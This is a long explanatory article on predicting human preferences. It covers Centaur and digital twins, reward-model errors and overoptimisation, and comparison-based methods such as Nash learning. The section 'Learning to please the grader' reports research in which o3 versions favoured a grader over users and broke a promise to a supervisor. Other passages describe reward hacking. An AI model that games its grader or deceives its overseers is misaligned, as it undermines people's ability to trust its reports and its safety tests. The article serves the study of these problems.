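Centaur did better than the alternatives each time, and it did well on six other kinds of experiment absent from its training data, including moral decisions and economic games. But the comparisons vary in difficulty. The magic-carpet experiment has the same underlying structure as the spaceship one, which Centaur had trained on. The specialised model that Centaur was compared with on three slot machines had been fitted to an experiment with two, and it barely beat random guessing.

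The 64% accuracy that news reports often give for Centaur comes from a single study in Binz and colleagues' paper, in which participants had to guess how someone else had played four economic games. Centaur, standing in for a participant, guessed right 64% of the time when the other player was human and 35% of the time when it was an artificial agent. Binz and colleagues included this test because people show the same pattern. Live Science's *New AI system can 'predict human behavior in any situation'* presents the 64% as a measure of how well Centaur predicts people in general. By coincidence, Centaur's average score on the 160 experiments also converts to 64%, but that is a typical probability, not the share of choices it predicted correctly.

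The only information Centaur has about a person is what she has done so far in the same experiment, so it is not a digital twin either. Binz and colleagues say that they neglected individual differences such as age and personality in their dataset, and hope to add them. Peng and colleagues' twins did worse when built on Centaur than on GPT, though the cause may have been the older Llama model underlying Centaur or the way the researchers formatted the questions.

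### Does Centaur rely on a shortcut?

People's choices in an experiment tend to follow patterns, and a model can use these to predict choices without accounting for how the task works. Suppose someone plays two slot machines, and the better machine changes from the left one to the right one halfway through. Predicting that she will repeat her last choice is right almost every time, except around the switch, even though this rule includes nothing about slot machines or her wish to win.

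In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) report that much of Centaur's advantage over specialised models comes from patterns in a person's earlier choices. Centaur still beat those models when the researchers removed the task from the prompt. On other tasks, it did worse than the specialised models once the researchers removed the person's earlier choices.

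Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the prompts for the four tasks that Centaur predicts best. When they deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an order to press J every time, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. When they left only the sequence of keys each person had pressed, Centaur still beat those models on two. They conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions.

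The order to press J is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompt still contained the person's earlier key presses. If she had been pressing other keys as well, she wasn't following the order, and a good predictor should have ignored it. Centaur also did significantly better with the original instructions than with any of the altered versions, so it uses the task description as well as the patterns in earlier responses.

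Binz and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply, but later work offers a partial defence. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that past choices influence later ones regardless of how they turned out. If people act out of habit, a model that predicts them should use those habits. But a repeated choice may come from habit, from a belief that the option is good, or from both, and a model can predict the choice without distinguishing between these causes.

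Relying on past choices is riskier when the model isn't corrected by the person's real choices along the way. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between predicting a person's next choice from her real earlier choices and generating a whole sequence, in which each prediction builds on the model's previous ones. In a slot-machine task with a switch halfway through, Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama did. When Centaur generated the whole sequence, it adapted only weakly to the switch, and in some runs it chose the same machine throughout. The choices it was predicting in this task came from a simulated learner, so the comparison with people is indirect.

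Two other tests compared Centaur with human data. In the first, people explored more when they had six choices left than when they had one, but Centaur did not when it played on its own. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur behaved like people in the same task, with an average reward of 54.1 against 52.8 for participants and a similar amount of exploration. The two studies measured different things, and a model can match people's average results without matching how their choices change over time. In the second test, a card-sorting task that was not in Centaur's training data, a specialised model was better than Centaur at both predicting the next choice and generating whole sequences.

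A system that plans several steps ahead for someone has to base its later predictions on its earlier ones. To judge a month-long plan, it has to predict how she will respond in the first week, then use that prediction to predict how she will respond in the second week, and so on. A high score for predicting a person's next choice doesn't show that a system can do this.

### Individuals and populations

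A model can predict a population well and individuals badly, or the reverse. Suppose 60% of people would answer yes to a question and a model can't distinguish them from the rest. If it predicts yes for everyone, it will be correct for 60% of individuals but wrongly predict that the population is unanimous. If it predicts yes at random 60% of the time, it will get the population right but be correct for only 52% of individuals on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). *Mind the Gaps* (2026), which reviews attempts to simulate people, notes that a closer match to the distribution of answers can reduce accuracy on individual responses.

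A model can have a low average error and still predict individuals poorly. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports tests of whether models could fill in personality questionnaires for particular people from samples of their writing. In many cases, the average error was low because the models stayed close to typical scores, which predict unusual people poorly. GPT-4 showed the clearest signs of predicting individuals, but only for some traits.

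Market research is well suited to predictions about populations, because a company choosing between two toothpastes needs to know which will appeal more to its customers overall and can tolerate many mistakes about individual shoppers. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier et al., 2025) compared language models simulating consumers with 9,300 human responses to 57 surveys about personal care products. When asked for a number, the models gave an unrealistic spread of ratings. The researchers instead had them reply in words, and turned each reply into a rating by measuring its similarity to a set of reference statements. This method achieved 90% of human test-retest reliability and a realistic spread of ratings. The result covers only what people say they would buy, in one familiar kind of market.

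Simulated populations are less dependable elsewhere. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' average answer was 0.35 standard deviations from the human average, which they say is about as far off as a survey of ten people would be. Giving the twins more personal information did not make the averages more accurate. Park and colleagues did better on the General Social Survey, where the interview and surveys reduced the gap from 0.31 to 0.16 standard deviations. By the same rough arithmetic, a gap of 0.16 is equivalent to a survey of about 40 people.

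Their twins also exaggerated the effects in five published experiments. Even with full information, the simulated effect was typically 4.9 times as large as the real one. The twins got the relative sizes right, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effects, but five experiments are too few to establish much.

Researchers can reduce such errors by also surveying some real people and using their answers to correct the model's. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes several methods for doing this, which improve precision when the model's predictions are informative. How many fewer human participants a team needs depends on what it wants to estimate, so a digital twin that works well for estimating average opinions may still not help estimate the effect of a new policy.

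### Are newer models better?

General improvements in language models seem to have helped only modestly. In Park and colleagues' study, the ratio for interview-based twins rose from 85% with GPT-4o to 87% with Claude Opus 5.5, although the analysis may have changed in other ways. Demographic twins gained more, rising from about 70% to 76%. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini, but got their best overall results from GPT-4.1, with a correlation of 0.232 after they removed the randomness from its answers. They ran their human studies in the spring of 2025, so a current model might do better on the same questions, as Claude Opus 5.5 did on the measure of excess similarity to the generic model.

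One reason for the slow progress may be that developers train chatbots to be helpful and correct rather than to resemble people. A model that gives the correct answer will mispredict a person who would get it wrong. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) raises this problem and introduces a successor to Centaur's dataset. The new dataset has about 208,000 participants and includes details about them such as age and nationality, which should make it easier to study individual differences.

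Training models on human answers has had a larger effect. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model than the leading ones, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the questions being tested. Its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, higher than that of Claude Opus 5.5 without such training. The same training with only demographic information reached 62.2%, so the higher accuracy depended on more detailed information about the individual as well as on other people's answers. But this method requires hundreds of people to have already answered the question, so it can't be used for questions about a plan that an AI system has just generated.

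The main test of Centaur used new participants in experiments it had trained on. Newer projects test models on less familiar material. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) sets aside whole studies from psychology and management journals for testing, and *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) uses 18 experiments that were not in Centaur's training data. These tests better show whether a model can predict people in new situations, though the journal studies concern groups rather than particular people.

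Better information about the person might help more than a better model. Park and colleagues suggest combining what people say about themselves with records of what they do. They cite earlier work in which a model used a record of someone's everyday computer use, collected with their consent, to predict their later behaviour accurately and with well-calibrated confidence. Such records might predict choices that require people to give something up, which interviews failed to predict. But they would also contain habits and lapses that the person might want an assistant to ignore.

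## What happens when a system optimises predicted preferences

A digital twin that gets a quarter of a person's answers wrong may still be good enough for a survey. The same error rate can do much more harm when a second system uses the predictions as its target, because that system will select whatever scores highest, and some options score highest only because the predictions are wrong.

Chatbot developers have years of experience with optimising predicted preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they fit a reward model to people's comparisons of a language model's answers, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model unchanged. The language model generates n answers to each prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

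The people comparing answers see only the kinds that the original model tends to write. Optimising the model for predicted preferences changes its answers, so the reward model soon has to score text unlike any it has learned from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, therefore treats this distribution shift as a central concern of the method.

### Accuracy on varied and individual preferences

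In most tests of reward models, one answer counts as better for everybody. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests them on tasks where the best answer depends on who is asking. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers in different styles and four requests, each suited to one of the answers. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits someone who asks for the precise legal meaning, while a long, chatty one suits someone running a safety workshop for teenagers.

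The best of 24 reward models preferred the right answer to a single alternative 70% of the time (guessing would give 50%), but ranked it above all three alternatives only 49% of the time (guessing would give 25%). The lower figure is the relevant one for a system that has to pick from several options. The test was a fairly easy version of the problem, since each request described what the user wanted. But people inspected only a fifth of the items, so some apparent errors may be defensible choices.

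Reward models also predict real people's judgements poorly. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) extracted facts about users from their past conversations and had language models write answers tailored to those facts. Three raters compared each tailored answer with a generic one, and judged 54.6% of the tailored answers no better. The scores from reward models trained on such ratings correlated only weakly with the raters' judgements, at about 0.3. The best general-purpose language model did slightly better as a judge, at about 0.37.

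Part of the shortfall comes from the raters, whose scores had a correlation of only 0.325 with one another. But averaging three raters' scores removes some of this disagreement. By a standard formula, a predictor that captured everything the raters had in common could reach a correlation of about 0.77 with their average score. The raters were also judging on behalf of other people, so even matching their scores perfectly would not have shown what the users themselves wanted.

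Several of the language models scored answers higher for openly mentioning a fact about the user, with phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning". The human raters showed almost no such preference. A chatbot trained on those models' scores would probably learn to mention such facts whether or not they helped.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found that modelling users' individual tastes did not make predictions of their choices more accurate. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* tests whether reward models do badly because they average everyone's tastes together, by splitting each user's preferences into a shared part and a personal part. On one dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons per user, this method correctly predicted 67% of new choices, compared with 64% for an existing reward model. The whole gain came from the shared part, as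 removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For new users, a personal adjustment based on five choices made predictions about one point less accurate. The personal part also didn't help on a second dataset, which had far fewer comparisons per user.

People may still want different things. In a test on artificial users with strongly opposed tastes, the method predicted 91% of choices using each user's own preferences and 52% using a single shared set. It can evidently find individual preferences that are strong and simple. Real people's preferences may be weaker, or take a form the method cannot represent.

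Another approach is to put a user's past choices in the prompt and have the reward model infer her preferences from them. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by swapping the labels, so that every answer the user had rejected appeared as the one she chose. Most predictions should then have reversed, but about 86% of the initially correct ones stayed the same. The models did use the examples, because their accuracy in training was far lower without them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as the topics of the user's earlier questions. Their own method adjusts some of the model's weights to fit each user's choices, and it improved accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over the best alternatives.

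Average scores can also hide errors that cancel out. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) found that leading reward models avoided stereotypes about race and religion but favoured stereotypes about gender and profession, which made their overall bias look close to zero. Small changes to a test can greatly change its results. One model picked the morally acceptable action in 39% of pairs under one prompt and 99.6% under another.

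### What a comparison leaves out

A choice between two options conveys at most one bit of information, as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question, and doesn't reveal the reason for the choice. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone teaching a robot arm to pick up a box that is big enough for toys. In every comparison, she chooses a large red box over a small blue one. A reward model that has learned to favour red boxes will make no errors on this data, but given a large blue box and a small red one, it may pick the small one.

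More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would fit both rules equally well. The pantry's owner might choose a small bag of chips over a large one every time because she wants to eat less, spend less or save shelf space. Her choices would look the same in each case, so a system couldn't use them alone to predict whether she would like a large bag at half price, which depends on her reason.

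### Why a low average error is not enough

Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 outputs. It scores 999 of them correctly, and the best of these is worth 1. The remaining output is worth 0, but the model gives it a score of 2. The average error is only 2 ÷ 1,000, or 0.002, so the model would do very well on a test of average error. Yet a system that picks the highest-scoring output will pick the bad one every time. Its regret, the value lost by not picking the best output, is 1, which is the largest possible if true values run from 0 to 1.

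Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an *error-regret mismatch*. They prove that a low enough average error does guarantee low regret, provided that every possible output has some chance of appearing in the data. How low it must be depends on the rarest output. For a single choice among fixed options, their condition simplifies to

average error < (probability of the rarest output × largest acceptable regret) / √2

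The formula measures error as a share of the range of true rewards, and regret on a scale from 0 to 1. If the rarest output appears once in 1,000 outputs and the largest acceptable regret is 0.5, the average error must be below about 0.00035, less than a fifth of the error in the example. If the rarest output appears once in a million, the limit is a thousand times lower. A chatbot can produce so many different answers that some will be far rarer than that, so no realistic amount of training could meet the condition.

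For any fixed level of average error, some realistic sets of training data allow high regret. It is enough for the data to hardly cover one bad behaviour, because a reward model can then greatly overrate that behaviour without raising the average error much. In a post about the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The reward model may have learned to penalise ordinary harmful answers, but its training data probably contain very few harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. If the reward model scores those answers highly, training can lead the chatbot to write them.

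Developers could add examples of that style to the data, but there are many other styles. If there are 500 distinct ways to give a harmful answer, at least one must account for no more than 1 in 500 examples (0.2%), however developers divide up the data. Fluri and colleagues use this kind of argument to show that in some cases, no set of training data is safe at a given level of error.

These worst-case results show that a reward model could have low average error and still be harmful, but they don't show how often training produces such a model. Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than worst-case theory predicts, and calls the results "weak evidence" that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes uses.

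### Overoptimisation

A system doesn't have to search every possible output to run into this problem. Take the same example, but let the true values of the ordinary outputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The system draws n outputs at random and returns the one with the highest score:

| Outputs drawn (n) | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
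| 30 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 1.99 | 0.01 |

Drawing a few outputs and choosing the one with the highest predicted preference score helps, because the system finds better outputs and rarely draws the bad one that scores highly. The true value peaks at around 30 draws and then falls sharply, while the score keeps rising. Anyone watching only the score would think the system was still improving. Researchers call this pattern *overoptimisation*.

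Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for people. They treated its scores as the truth and trained smaller reward models on its choices. For best-of-n sampling, the true score followed the formula

true score = d × (α − β × d)

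Here d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The true score rises until d = α/(2β), then falls. The formula came from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt and correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

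Larger reward models and more data gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Using a larger language model did not worsen overoptimisation.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern for methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

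Optimising predicted preferences doesn't always reduce the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount will still pick the best one. It also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward can keep rising, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The result depends on whether the reward model's errors favour outputs that the optimiser can find.

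How much optimisation can a given amount of data support? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a simple answer. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence from the original model, the attainable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

Once the amount of optimisation, K, exceeds about the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M, further optimisation brings no benefit and may do harm. More data allow more optimisation, but the returns are very small. In the formula's simplest form, squaring the number of comparisons from 600 to 360,000 would raise the attainable improvement by only about 41%.

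The researchers tested how the improvement grew across 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The prediction fitted the results closely, and still fitted well when random noise changed a third of the labels. As in the 2022 study, a large reward model stood in for people. Real people's errors follow patterns, such as the preference reversals between choosing and pricing bets, so more data would not average the errors out.

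### Learning to please the grader

A chatbot trained with a reward model could learn to do what people want or to do whatever gets a high score, and a better reward model doesn't determine which it learns. Its behaviour will look the same as long as the two coincide.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model follows the preferences of its grader or those of users and its developer. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote thousands of fictional articles, memos and transcripts in which OpenAI's automatic grader preferred one style of computer code, while users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy then wrote code in the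 style its documents said the grader preferred, the model was following the grader's preferences over those of users or leadership.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more on average, against both users and leadership. When the documents described a conflict between users and leadership instead, the results changed much less between versions, so the trend was specific to the grader. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that the increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

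In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but then needed the tool to finish its task. Some copies had learned from the documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task while leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse. A late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time in the first case and 9% in the second, compared with 40% and 24% for an early version. The late version's honesty therefore depended more on what it had learned the grader rewarded.

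The grader in these experiments checks code rather than predicting human taste, and the versions of o3 tested were not the one the public used. But developers also use reward models as graders, and training with them could plausibly have the same effect. A chatbot that had learned to score highly with a reward model might treat people well only when it predicted that doing so would score highly. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model that behaves this way could also do well in safety tests, because those have graders too.

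### Staying close to the original model

The most common remedy is a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. With this penalty, the ideal result of training has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(score / λ)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Return to the output that appears once in 1,000 times and has a score of 2. Suppose that half of the other outputs are worth 1, half are worth 0, and the reward model scores them all correctly. The new model's outputs would then be:

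| Strength of the penalty (λ) | Overrated output | Outputs worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.8% | 2.2% |
| 0.2 | 22.8% | 76.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 86.9% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 72.8% |

Here, a penalty of 0.5 nearly eliminates the bad output and still improves on the original model, which gave outputs worth 1 only half the time. A stronger penalty reduces that improvement.

But a larger error can add less to the average error if the output is rarer. Suppose the bad output appears once in a million outputs and has a score of 10. The average error is then 0.00001, 200 times smaller than before. With the same penalty of 0.5, the new model would produce the bad output 99% of the time.

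Fluri and colleagues prove that if the reward model's error is low enough, training with a penalty is guaranteed to improve on the original model, unless that model was already the best available under the penalty. But for any fixed error and any fixed penalty, the guarantee fails if every prompt has some bad answer that the original model is sufficiently unlikely to give, because the reward model has less data about answers the original model rarely gives. Most chatbots probably meet this condition, since they assign almost all probability to a tiny share of possible answers.

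In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues found that penalising a model for moving away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty did not improve the true score at a given distance from the original model, though they cautioned that this might depend on their settings. Stopping early is still useful if developers know when to stop, but for that they need a measure of quality other than the reward model's score.

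### Ensembles, reasons and fresh feedback

Developers can also train several reward models and trust a high score only when the models agree. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which such ensembles reduced overoptimisation, though one found that they did not eliminate it. Ensembles help most when the models make different mistakes. If all of them had learned from comparisons between large red boxes and small blue ones, they might all favour red.

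Asking people for their reasons addresses that problem more directly. Hwang and colleagues propose a method in which a person adds a short explanation of their choice, such as "because it picks up the large box". A language model turns the explanation into a direction in the space that the reward model uses to represent behaviour, and training encourages the reward model to predict the choice from differences along that direction. In simulated robot tasks, this made the reward model up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives when misleading cues such as colour changed. Robots trained with it did up to twice as well on new tasks.

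This is promising when the reason is simple and the person knows it. It is less clear how well it would work for decisions like the kidney comparisons, where participants tended to name more facts than their answers seemed to depend on.

Fresh feedback is the most direct remedy for distribution shift. Developers train the model for a while, ask people to compare its new answers, and update the reward model before continuing. In the example with one overrated output, this would work almost at once. The system would keep producing the bad output, people would reject it, and the reward model would learn to score it correctly. The slow improvement that Aouad and colleagues found may not apply here, because they studied comparisons chosen in advance and left for future work the case where feedback adapts to the model.

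Fresh feedback reveals an error only after the system has started to exploit it, which is acceptable when the result is a bad joke but not when it is an irreversible purchase. If there are hundreds of bad styles, fixing one may lead the optimiser to another. Feedback also depends on people being able to recognise a bad answer. Højmark and colleagues warn that if a model has learned to please its grader, training against its bad behaviour may only teach it what the grader now rewards.

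## How a planning system can work from comparisons

A planning system may not need to predict what a person wants if it can show her some of the plans it is considering and ask which she prefers. Paul Christiano set out this idea in *Optimizing with comparisons*, a post on his AI control blog that also appears on Arbital.

He starts by noting that a plan is hard to rate on its own. Suppose an assistant finds a 14-hour flight for $400 and asks its user to score it between 0 and 1. Her score should depend on what other flights there were and how good a flight the assistant could have found, and she may not know either. If the assistant shows her two flights instead, she only has to pick the one she prefers.

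Scores also have to be sensitive and consistent, which is difficult. If two plans differ in a way she cares about, their scores must differ too, or the system isn't rewarded for small improvements. But she also has to use the scale the same way every time. If two flights deserve 0.71 and 0.72, and her scores typically miss by about 0.05 in either direction, the better flight will get the higher score only about 56% of the time. If she compares the flights side by side, she can see that they differ only in that one leaves at a more convenient hour.

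### The comparison function

Christiano represents her answers with a comparison function, C(a, b), which takes values from −1 to 1. It is positive if she prefers plan a, negative if she prefers plan b, and further from zero the stronger her preference. He suggests that people might find it easiest to answer only 1 or −1, perhaps with 0 for a tie.

The function should satisfy C(a, b) = −C(b, a), so that swapping the plans only reverses the sign. People may break this rule, for example by favouring whichever plan they see first. The system can correct for this by asking in both orders and using ½ × (C(a, b) − C(b, a)). If someone picks the first plan both times, the result is ½ × (1 − 1) = 0, a tie.

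Most optimisation methods need only comparisons. In the simplest, the system generates several plans, the person compares them, and the system carries out the one she prefers. A system can also make a small change to a plan and keep it if she prefers the new version.

In evolutionary search, a system keeps a population of plans, copies the fittest with small changes and discards the rest. The fitness of a plan x can be the average of C(x, y) over plans y drawn from the same population. A plan that beats six of nine rivals and loses to the other three has a fitness of (6 − 3)/9, or about 0.33.

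Gradient training adjusts the parameters of the model that writes the plans. The system draws two plans from the model, gets a comparison of them and makes plans like the preferred one more likely. But because both plans come from the same model, either is equally likely to come first. The average of C is therefore always 0, and no change to the model could raise it. Christiano's solution is to treat the second plan as fixed and adjust the model only through the first, which in effect trains it to write plans that are preferred to its current ones.

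### When preferences run in a circle

If a person's comparisons come from an underlying score V, so that C(a, b) = V(a) − V(b), all these methods are looking for the plan with the highest V. But comparisons don't have to come from a score. Consider a traveller who compares two flights by counting which is better on more of three things, price, time and legroom:

| Flight | Price | Hours | Legroom |
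|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | $400 | 14 | 29 inches |
| Roomy | $600 | 18 | 34 inches |
| Fast | $800 | 10 | 31 inches |

She prefers the cheap flight to the roomy one because it costs less and takes less time. She prefers the roomy flight to the fast one because it costs less and has more legroom. And she prefers the fast flight to the cheap one because it takes less time and has more legroom. No reward function can represent these preferences, because the reward for the cheap flight would have to be higher than itself.

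A group's majority preferences can form a circle even when no member's preferences do. Say three friends rank the flights, from best to worst, as cheap, roomy, fast; roomy, fast, cheap; and fast, cheap, roomy. Two of the three prefer the cheap flight to the roomy one, two prefer the roomy one to the fast one, and two prefer the fast one to the cheap one, which is the same circle as in the traveller's preferences.

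So what would a system be optimising here? Christiano's answer is to treat C as the payoff in a game. Two players each name a flight without knowing the other's choice, and the one whose flight the traveller prefers wins a point from the other. To see what happens to a bad option, add a red-eye flight that costs $900, takes 22 hours and has 28 inches of legroom. The first player's payoffs are:

| First player names | Against cheap | Against roomy | Against fast | Against red-eye |
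|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Roomy | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fast | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red-eye | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Without the red-eye, this game is rock-paper-scissors. If a player always names the cheap flight, an opponent who notices can win by naming the fast one. Naming each of the three flights a third of the time prevents this. The player's average payoff is then (0 − 1 + 1)/3 = 0 against the cheap flight and also 0 against each of the other two, and she always wins against the red-eye.

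This mixture is the game's *minimax equilibrium*, the strategy with the best worst-case result. It gives the red-eye no weight, because a player who named the red-eye 10% of the time and divided the rest equally among the other flights would have an average payoff of −0.1 against each of those flights. The system would therefore pick one of the three decent flights at random.

The system's choice will beat any proposed alternative at least as often as it loses to it. Christiano adds that no other plan is reliably better than any plan the system might pick, because for any proposed replacement, there is some third option against which the original does better than the replacement does. For example, the traveller prefers the fast flight to the cheap one, but the cheap flight beats the roomy one and the fast flight loses to it, so switching to the fast flight isn't a clear improvement. This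 is basically enough to make Christiano happy with an AI's behaviour, even when C records only which plan is better and not by how much.

### The von Neumann winner

Researchers who study search engines reached the same solution independently of the AI safety literature. A search engine can mix two rankings of the same results and see which ranking's links people click. In the *dueling bandits* problem, a learner must find the best of many options from head-to-head comparisons like this one, whose results are partly random. Most early work assumed that some option would beat every other one, which is called a Condorcet winner. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, point out that in practice there is often no such option.

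They propose looking instead for a *von Neumann winner*, a way of choosing at random that has at least a 50% chance of beating any option. It is the minimax equilibrium of the game above, so one always exists, by a theorem John von Neumann proved in 1928. If there is a Condorcet winner, the von Neumann winner picks it every time.

Listing an option twice doesn't change how often the von Neumann winner picks the other options, but it can change the result if the system chooses whichever option beats the most others. This matters because a planning system may well generate several versions of what is really one plan. In the flight example, the cheap, roomy and fast flights would tie with two wins each. But airlines often sell the same seats under two flight numbers. If the roomy flight is listed twice, the cheap flight has three wins and comes out on top, although the flights haven't changed.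 The von Neumann winner still picks the cheap flight a third of the time, the fast flight a third of the time, and one of the two roomy listings the rest of the time.

A single learner can find the equilibrium by playing against itself. Christiano noted this possibility in his post, and Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) proved it in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The game is the same for both players, so two identical learners would receive identical feedback and stay identical, which makes the second redundant. Using one learner also avoids training two against each other, which is often unstable.

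In the method developed by Swamy and colleagues, the system generates several attempts at a task, compares each with the others and rewards it according to the share of comparisons it wins. An attempt that beats three of four rivals gets 0.75. On simulated movement tasks, this method needed less experience to learn than one that fitted a reward model. When the researchers combined the preferences of several simulated groups so that they formed a circle, in which each option lost to another, their method consistently found the equilibrium mixture of options, while the reward-model method always settled on a single option.

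### Nash learning from human feedback

Christiano thought comparisons would be most useful for training a model to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. Reward models do this by giving each output a separate score. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) drops the separate scores.

They first train a *preference model*, which reads a prompt x and two answers together and estimates P(y ≻ y′ | x), the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer answer y to answer y′. They then look for the policy

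π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

This is the von Neumann winner again, the policy that does best against its toughest opponent. Since C = 2P − 1, the game is the same as Christiano's. "Nash" refers to the mathematician John Nash, whose more general notion of equilibrium includes this one.

Nash learning and training on a reward model can give different results when people disagree. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of about equal size whose preferences among three answers form a circle. If the first group makes up 32.3% of people and the other two 33.8% each, a chatbot trained to maximise a reward model's score will always give the first answer. A slight change in the group sizes can make it always give the second instead. With Nash learning, the chatbot gives the three answers 33.8%, 33.8% and 32.3% of the time, and these shares change only slightly when the group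 sizes change slightly.

A preference model should also generalize better to new kinds of answers. A reward model's score for an answer depends partly on which other answers people compared it with, as a chess player's rating depends on their opponents. With unlimited data, a preference model's estimate for a pair of answers would not depend on how researchers chose the pairs for comparison. With limited data, it can still be wrong about unfamiliar answers, though Munos and colleagues expect it to be less sensitive to that choice than a reward model.

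The second stage is harder than ordinary training because the policy can circle around the equilibrium without settling on it. Often only the average of all past versions converges, and storing every version of a large language model is impractical. Munos and colleagues avoid this by training the current policy against a blend of itself and the original policy. They prove that the latest version approaches the equilibrium of a game with a KL penalty, and that doubling the number of training steps roughly halves the bound on the remaining distance.

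They tested the method on summarising text, using PaLM 2, a large language model, as the judge. It picked the best version's summaries over those of a conventionally trained model 59.8% of the time. They caution that this wasn't meant as a fair comparison, since the two methods learned from different models of people's preferences.

In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove that, after an initial phase, a known algorithm converges quickly to the equilibrium of the original game, with no penalty added. Their guarantee requires an equilibrium that gives every option some weight. The three decent flights meet this condition, but adding the red-eye violates it, and a system that generates plans freely will produce many similarly poor options.

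*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares training methods by how well they serve a varied population. It divides the highest average utility any policy could give users by the average utility the trained policy gives them, and takes the worst case. The ratio depends on how consistently people choose, written β. When β is large, the ratio is about β/2 for Nash learning, the lowest any method can guarantee, and at least about β for standard training with a reward model. With β = 20, users might get a tenth of the best possible average from Nash learning and a twentieth or less from the standard method. If the trained model must also stay close to the original model, the standard method can do far worse, depending on which pairs people compared, while the ratio for Nash learning stays the same.

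Researchers know less about how to learn the equilibrium while still collecting comparisons, as an assistant would. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the theory of this case as limited. It proposes a method that actively explores new answers and needs neither a separate preference model nor a routine for solving the whole game at each step.

### How many comparisons does it take?

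A person has to answer far fewer questions to pick the best plan than to rank them all. If her answers are consistent, a knockout tournament finds the best of eight plans in 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 comparisons. Fewer would not be enough, because each of the other seven plans has to lose at least once.

Ranking all eight takes at least 16 comparisons in the worst case. There are 40,320 possible orders, and in the worst case an answer rules out no more than half of those that remain. Fifteen answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁵ = 32,768 orders, which is too few. The gap widens as the number of plans grows:

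| Plans | To find the best | To rank them all, at least | To compare every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 16 | 28 |
| 100 | 99 | 525 | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 8,530 | 499,500 |

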